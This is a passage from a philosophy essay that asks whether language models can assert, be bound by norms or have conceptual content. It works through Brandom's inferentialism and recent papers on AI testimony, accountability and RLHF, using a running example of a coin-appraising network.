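A normativist such as Brandom holds that anyone who asserts that Daphne directed the film is committed to the claim that the film's director is Daphne, whether or not she ever draws that conclusion. On this reading, failing to draw it doesn't change the content of her assertion. She has failed to acknowledge a commitment, as the collector fails to acknowledge her coin's melting point. But this applies to the model only if it made an assertion. If it merely produced a sentence, then English speakers gave the sentence its meaning, and the missing answer is a defect in a tool, like a page missing from an encyclopedia.

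The experiments measure causal role and are good at finding gaps in it, but they can't show that the model ought to have given the missing answer. The researchers supplied that standard when they decided that the reversal was valid and marked its absence as an error. The results still matter to a normativist, because a speaker who drew almost none of the consequences of her words would be no better than the parrot and could hardly be said to grasp what she was committed to.

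The two readings would still differ after retraining. If engineers trained the model until it answered in both directions through a single state, the functionalist could say that the state had acquired the content it lacked, or that the model could now use the state more reliably. Brandom could say at most that the model had become better at honouring a commitment, and only if it was able to undertake one.

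## Decide whether a language model is bound by norms of its own

Suppose Brandom is right that conceptual content needs norms. The larger network, which has a camera and was also trained on text, is now used in the dealer's shop, where it prints "This coin is copper" on a screen. Anyone who asserts that English sentence is committed to the coin's conducting electricity, but it isn't obvious that anyone has asserted it.

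Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is *whose norms* make the network's sentences right or wrong. English speakers have norms for using "copper" and engineers have standards for a useful product, but neither has to bind the network itself. The second is whether the network can *borrow* content from the public language it learned, as a printed catalogue of coins borrows its content from English. The third is whether the network must itself be *answerable*, so that others may properly challenge what it prints and expect it to give reasons or withdraw the claim. Readers can find mistakes in the catalogue, but they don't expect it to give reasons for its entries.

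### What Brandom asks of a machine

A machine passes the Turing test if people who talk to it can't tell it from a human speaker. Brandom (2007) accepts this test in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*. If a machine remained indistinguishable from human speakers however long the conversation lasted and however many topics it covered, he would see no point in denying that it was really talking and thinking.

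He is less impressed by the usual reason for expecting a computer to succeed. *Classical symbolic AI* starts from the idea that thinking is manipulating symbols according to definite rules, which is also what computers do. Brandom thinks this draws attention to symbols when the important question is about algorithms. Someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a recipe, and people can learn to multiply and subtract before they can divide. On his formulation, artificial intelligence is possible if the ability to use a language resembles long division in both respects:

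1. An algorithm could combine some simpler abilities into the ability to use a language.
2. Something that used no language at all could have each of those simpler abilities.

Classical symbolic AI is one version of this claim, so an argument against the claim also counts against that version. Brandom's argument concerns *updating*, the ability to adjust one's other beliefs after acquiring a new one. When the collector learns that a magnet attracts her coin, what she should give up depends on everything else she believes. She also has to ignore a great deal. Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" if his fridge is on, so whenever the fridge starts, the collector's coin comes to consist of fridgeons. That change shouldn't make her reconsider whether the coin conducts electricity. But Brandom thinks she can't make it a rule to ignore fridgeons, because for any such property we can describe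 a situation in which some important conclusion depends on it.

He argues that a speaker must be able to tell, for each inference, which of these countless properties matter and ignore the rest. Nobody can ignore what they can't attend to, and creatures without language can't attend to most of these properties, because constructing them takes language. He concludes that there is no reason to expect an algorithm to build this skill out of abilities that such creatures have, though he doesn't claim that the argument is "knock-down".

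### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

Brandom's lecture doesn't discuss neural networks. A language model runs on multiplication, addition and a few other simple functions, which a calculator can perform without using a language. If the model can update its beliefs, then an algorithm can build that ability out of simpler ones, and Brandom's expectation that none could was wrong. He therefore can't use that expectation to show that the model doesn't update its beliefs.

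Someone could defend him by saying that the chips do the multiplying and the model doesn't multiply in order to talk, just as the collector doesn't speak by firing neurons in the same sense that she divides by subtracting. That seems fair, but then the argument doesn't apply to language models, because nobody needs to claim that they talk by doing simpler things in this sense.

Either way, we have to find out what the model can do. The engineers could tell the network that the dealer's fridge has just come on and ask whether a coin that passed a conductivity test still counts as a conductor. Its answer shouldn't change. They could then add that the tester shares a circuit with the fridge and gives false readings whenever the fridge is running. Now the network should withdraw its conclusion, or at least ask when the test took place. The model that used an inverse cube law for gravity and also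 called that law false shows that updating can fail badly. But Brandom treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a model can fail in some cases and still have some understanding.

He also considers the objection that human infants learn to speak, as our ancestors did, despite starting without language. He answers that people acquire many abilities by *training*, without any algorithm that builds the new ability from old ones. People learn to catch a ball by practicing, for example, but nobody can say in advance which of their abilities make the practice work. In its most basic form, training has four stages: the learner meets a stimulus, the learner responds, the trainer reacts to the response, and the learner's dispositions change as a result.

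Engineers train language models in much the same way, except that they specify the learning rule in advance. Like teachers, they still have to run the training to discover which abilities it produces. The finished model runs as an algorithm that nobody wrote, so Brandom's contrast between algorithms and training gives no reason to exclude the model. His account of training also doesn't show that a trained model is bound by norms, since people can also train pigeons, which aren't bound by norms.

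### The case from responsibility

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's account to argue that machines can't assert anything. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Judging and asserting are actions for which whoever performs them is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't judge or assert anything.
4. So a machine's outputs have no conceptual content, and by themselves they give nobody a reason for belief.

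Sparrow and Flenady support the second step by citing wide agreement among people who write about the ethics of AI. They also argue, drawing on Wittgenstein, that we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by a person's face, voice and movements, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet has none of these. They admit that this reason is controversial, but say that readers who deny that machines are moral agents for other reasons can still accept their argument.

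I think the reason matters more than Sparrow and Flenady allow. The agreement they cite is about moral responsibility, such as responsibility for harm. When Brandom says that the collector is responsible for her claim, he means that she has to justify it if someone properly challenges it. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two kinds of responsibility by noting that people feel shame about bad judgements and that professional bodies punish some of them. But when the dealer challenges the collector's claim, he wants a reason or a retraction. Even if machines can't be moral agents because they can't suffer, we still need an argument that they can't owe anyone a reason.

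Sparrow and Flenady also argue from action. In an example of Brandom's, a two-year-old walks into a room and says "The house is on fire", but doesn't know that this is a reason to leave, so she can't really mean it. They allow that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green. But they say it couldn't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to, and they think this counts against its having the concept *red*. Whether a model can stop at a light depends on what engineers connect it to. The network in the dealer's shop can put a copper coin in the copper bin. That leaves the claim about responsibility, which the example was supposed to support.

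Sparrow and Flenady also explain why machines seem to tell us things. If the dealer checks the network's results for months and then relies on them, he vouches for the network. His endorsement turns "This coin is copper" into a claim that someone will defend, and customers may then treat it as a reason. If the coin turns out to be steel, he can't pass responsibility to the network. "The machine said so" may excuse him, but it doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady call the missing responsibility a *testimony gap*. They think communities can manage the gap by agreeing on who may vouch for which machines, but can never close it.

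### The case from rules and standing

The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing following a rule from merely conforming to a regularity. Sambrotta (2026) summarises and extends it in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. Children learn to speak among people who correct them and treat what they say as a commitment, whereas language models learn which words tend to follow which. According to the article, later training on human feedback doesn't remove this difference, because the norms that guide the learning are still statistical. A model can give reasons, respond to challenges and take back what it said, but it only simulates assertion.

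Sambrotta agrees that behaving indistinguishably from a competent speaker isn't enough for understanding. This looks stricter than Brandom's position in his lecture, where he accepts the Turing test. The two views could be partly reconciled, since an unlimited conversation would give people many chances to hold the machine to what it said earlier, and a machine that never honoured its commitments would eventually fail the test. But if a machine did honour them for as long as anyone talked to it, Brandom's lecture gives us no reason to call the result a simulation.

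A stricter version of the view excludes evidence from behaviour altogether. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people talk with language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness and bear responsibility. On this view, to undertake a commitment is to have a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if you lose an entitlement. Some models can report on their own internal states with limited reliability, but Fenoglio's view treats these reports as causal effects, not commitments. Making models more capable wouldn't change this, because no ability is itself a position in such a practice.

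Suppose a town registers the dealer's network as an official coin appraiser. The network compensates customers for its mistakes from its own account, has to answer written complaints, and loses its licence if it makes too many errors. Its weights haven't changed. If position alone mattered, and these arrangements were enough for a position, the network's outputs would become claims on the day of registration. If we find that absurd, we must think that some abilities matter too, and experiments can provide evidence about whether the network has them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required position, and denies only that we can infer that position from their abilities.

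### Inferentialists who would admit machines

Brandom's account can also support the opposite verdict. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses it to argue that the space of reasons is open to any AI system able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the great complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent this. He seems right about complexity, since nobody has to understand the collector's brain before asking why she thinks her coin is copper. But this doesn't settle the main dispute, because Fenoglio would deny that making the right moves is enough to play the game.

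Brandom calls creatures *sapient* if they can use concepts and *sentient* if they are aware of their surroundings in the way animals are. According to Sambrotta, philosophers widely assume that sapience requires sentience, but some have recently proposed separating the two. He cites Ryan Simonelli's article *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Inferentialists have an obvious reason to separate them. If grasping "copper" means mastering what follows from calling something copper, and what counts for and against it, it is hard to see why a speaker would also need to feel anything. Someone who has never felt an electric shock can still reason correctly about conductors. To argue from this that language models are sapient, one would also have to show that mastering these inferences is enough for sapience, even if the speaker is not responsible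 for her claims.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, see a different advantage in Brandom's theory. To apply a theory of meaning that begins with a speaker's intentions to a model, we must first decide whether the model has a mind. Brandom begins with social norms for using words, which seems to let us postpone that question. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models become subject to such norms when people rate their answers. They also regard training in which one model rates another's answers as a system of norms, even though no human is present in that exchange.

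They acknowledge that their interpretation is limited because Brandom's theory concerns separate propositions, while a network processes lists of numbers that vary continuously. They also leave open whether models are sapient. So they do not show that models have everything Brandom requires of a speaker, though they do identify a possible source of norms.

A different proposal relies on norms that don't depend on a community. In 2024 Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors concluded that norms of *coherence* apply to some language models but not to others. They measured how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Suppose the dealer's network assigns 0.8 to the coin's being copper and 0.4 to its not being copper. The two probabilities add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. If the network has beliefs, something is plausibly wrong with them, even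 if nobody notices. Brandom would reply that we can't assume the network has beliefs in order to explain why norms apply to it. But the proposal shows that being bound by norms needn't mean being answerable to other people, and someone who thinks coherence is the basic norm of belief has little reason to look for sanctions.

### Whether correction in training creates norms

Suppose that a rater sees the question "A magnet attracts this reddish coin. What is it made of?" and prefers the answer "Probably copper-plated steel" to the answer "Copper". In the usual method, which Arai and Tsugawa describe, engineers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. For each choice, training reduces the quantity

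L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ is the score of the other. If the scores are equal, L is about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, L falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, L rises to about 2.13. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the probabilities it started with.

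Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a *sanction* in Brandom's sense, like the beatings in his story about the hut. On their view, a claim is correct if a model ought to make it, and feedback from raters determines which claims those are. But Brandom told that story partly to show that sanctions aren't enough, since people can punish the wrong person. If "Copper" were the wrong answer simply because raters rejected it, they could never reject a right answer. Yet raters do make mistakes, and they may prefer a convincing falsehood to an awkward truth.

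Arai and Tsugawa accept something close to this consequence, because they combine Brandom's account with a *consensus theory* of truth, on which a community of speakers determines what is true. I don't think Brandom's account of commitment fits this theory, because on his account speakers are committed to what follows from their claims, whatever they believe. If the raters all believed that copper melts at 900 °C, they would train the model to say so, and both they and the model would be wrong.

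Training on raters' choices also doesn't distinguish between correcting a claim and disliking its style. One rater may reject "Copper" because it is false and another because it sounds curt, and both choices enter the calculation in the same way. A parent's "no" may be equally unclear to a child at first, but the child can later ask why, and the parent can explain that the coin sticks to a magnet. The model can't ask the rater for a reason or defend its answer during this kind of training.

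What a learner acquires can differ from the signal that guides its learning, so none of this supports the claim that models learn only statistical norms. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it doesn't follow that people's norms of arithmetic are about leaving descendants. A model that learns to predict text might likewise acquire states that lead from "a magnet attracts it" to "it isn't solid copper", because much of the text depends on such inferences. In some experiments, researchers swapped one concept for another and several conclusions changed with it, which is some evidence of such states. Once raters' preferences guide the training, its target is also no longer simply which words tend to occur together.

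I think training by feedback can give a model some of the skills it would need to take part in giving reasons, as Brandom's account of training allows. But the ratings alone don't bind the model to anything. Conversation after training is a better place to look for norms, because a user can challenge a claim and say why, and the model can respond.

### Between asserting and simulating

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) argue that language models produce *proto-assertions*. As Sambrotta presents their account, the ability to assert comes in degrees, and models have an intermediate form of it, like children who are beginning to speak. A small child who says "doggy" may withdraw the word when she learns that the animal is a fox, but be unable to say why. Her ability to assert seems to develop gradually.

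Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks the child partially grasps norms of inference, whereas models respond to different norms, which govern which words go together. If the previous argument is right, he can't establish this just by describing how engineers train models. We have to examine which inferences a model has mastered. The better objection to Williams and Bayne is that a child's status can change in a way a model's so far may not. Adults gradually hold the child to more of what she says, partly because they expect her to become a full participant. But this is a difference in how people treat children and models, and people could come to treat models differently.

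On another intermediate view, a model might make *proxy assertions* on behalf of a person or company, who is then committed to them, as when a spokesman makes a statement. Sambrotta objects that in ordinary use nobody clearly has that role. That is often true of a chatbot, but in the shop the dealer could put up a notice accepting responsibility for whatever the screen shows. Another proposal is that users engage in *make-believe*, treating the outputs as if someone had asserted them. Sambrotta develops this into the idea of a *degenerate speech act*, which has the form of an assertion but commits nobody to anything. This describes outputs well when nobody has accepted responsibility for them, but a dealer who has put up the notice is committed to what the screen shows.

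The title of a blog post by Belshaw, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, describes another intermediate position. The post is about the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's response to followers of John Searle who criticize language models. A chess engine that supplies a player's moves affects the game, and others can assess its moves by the standards of chess, but it can't resign or offer a draw. The dealer's network could similarly contribute premises and objections to an argument about a coin without being a party to the argument. If the collector says that the coin is copper and the network prints "Then why does a magnet attract it?", she has to deal with the objection whether or not the network is answerable for raising it.

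### Arguments that start elsewhere

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue, without relying on commitments, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it what the capital of France is. They then argue from these capacities to others. For instance, if ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, it presumably has beliefs about the answers. They say that they aren't functionalists and that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism. They also deny that studying a model's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states.

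They also criticise what they call the "just an X" fallacy. Sceptics say that a model completes text and conclude that it *just* completes text, but Michael Jordan was a basketball player without being just a basketball player. This is a good reply to people who try to settle the matter by mentioning statistics, but it doesn't answer Sparrow and Flenady, who say that responsibility is missing. Brandom would also question the initial observation that ChatGPT understands. For him, saying that someone understands a question partly means treating her as able to answer for her reply. If so, anyone who says that ChatGPT understands has already decided to treat it as a speaker, and we need to ask whether that decision is justified.

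*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues the opposite by appealing to speakers' intentions. When a person writes "bank", her intention helps determine whether she means a river bank or a financial one. The paper rejects the reply that a model needs no intentions of its own because it can defer to the speakers whose language it learned, and the reply that conceptual roles within the model could supply the meanings. It still accepts that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from them. A defender of borrowed content can answer that context often settles which sense of "bank" applies, as it does for a reader of an anonymous notice. But whoever wrote the notice presumably intended something, so this example doesn't show that context could settle the meaning by itself.

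These arguments make it harder to treat a model's lack of accountability as the only obstacle to its having content. If meaning requires intentions, a model could lack content even in a community that held it answerable for everything it printed. A model could also have content when nobody is entitled to hold it answerable for anything, if Cappelen and Dever are right.

### Whether treating a model as committed is enough

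In Brandom's account, people create normative statuses by treating one another as committed and entitled. Many users already talk to models this way, saying "But you told me it was copper" and expecting the model to explain itself. This might seem to give the models commitments.

It doesn't follow, because Brandom requires *reciprocal recognition*. Sparrow and Flenady explain this with his example of a good chess player. Someone doesn't become a good player just because she, or her admiring nephew, thinks she is one. Good players have to recognise her as one, and she has to recognise their judgement of chess in turn. If recognition has to go both ways, a child who scolds a doll for breaking a promise hasn't given the doll an obligation, since the doll can't recognise the child's authority to complain.

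Unlike the doll, a language model can keep track of what a user has said, point out that two of the user's claims conflict, and withdraw its own claim when the user shows it a magnet. This is much of what the dealer did when he kept score of the collector's commitments. A functionalist about recognition would say that a model that did all this well enough would recognise the user. Fenoglio would say that the model only produces texts that people interpret as recognition. As with inference, further measurements may not settle which view is right.

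It is also unclear who would have the commitment. Suppose the dealer's network runs in a thousand shops at once. In one conversation it outputs "This coin is copper", and in another it outputs "This coin is plated" about the same coin. If the network is a single speaker, it has undertaken incompatible commitments, like the man who promised to spend the day in his office and drive his friend to the airport. It may have no way to detect the conflict if the conversations share no records. If each conversation is a separate speaker, its commitments seem to end when someone closes the window, and a customer who returns a week later with a steel coin can complain only to the dealer. A person with amnesia is still bound by promises she has forgotten, but other people can find her and remind her of them. Engineers could give the network a lasting record and a single identity across shops, but until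 someone does that or something similar, it is hard to say what users would be holding to the commitment.

Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may succeed in referring to things and still produce false or unstable propositions, so he shifts attention from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability. For example, the network might refer to the coin in front of the customer, call it copper in the morning and plated in the afternoon, and never acknowledge that it had changed its verdict. Better reference wouldn't fix this, but a practice that required the network to acknowledge its earlier claims might.

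### From no accountability to no content

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines don't assert anything and that their outputs "lack conceptual content altogether". The second conclusion is the weakest part of their argument. When the dealer vouches for "This coin is copper", he endorses a definite claim, which he understands and could have refused to endorse if he had thought it false. If the words on the screen had no content until he vouched for them, he would have had nothing to refuse.

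They could answer that the content comes from the dealer, who reads the marks as English and forms a claim of his own. That is plausible, but it supports saying that the sentence has borrowed content rather than none. A customer who has never met the dealer can read the same screen and know what someone who asserted the sentence would be committed to. On Brandom's account, the norms of English can determine this even if no one has ever asserted that particular sentence. Denying that the network is accountable therefore threatens the claim that the network *means* anything by the printed sentence, but not the claim that the sentence has content.

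K is harder to classify, because nobody reads it as English. A teleosemanticist can still say that K represents copper because of what training selected it for, and Brandom can allow that K helps to produce sentences with borrowed content. But K doesn't automatically share the content that a sentence borrows. K might contribute to many different sentences, and the catalogue's printing press contributes to sentences about copper without containing any thoughts about it. Unlike the press, K may lead from evidence about a coin to appropriate conclusions. On Brandom's view, though, K could be a vehicle of judgement only if the network containing it could undertake commitments.

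That requirement would make a network's conceptual content depend on more than its weights and behaviour. Consider two networks with the same weights, one registered as an appraiser and the other running in a locked laboratory. Suppose that both answer every challenge equally well, keep lasting records and withdraw their mistakes, but only the registered network is accountable to anyone outside the laboratory. If conceptual content requires actual accountability, K has the content of a judgement in the first network but not in the second. Brandom could instead require only the *ability* to be held accountable, which both networks might have. He would then be much closer to the functionalist than the case against language models suggests, although he would still say that being held accountable can be described only in terms of norms.
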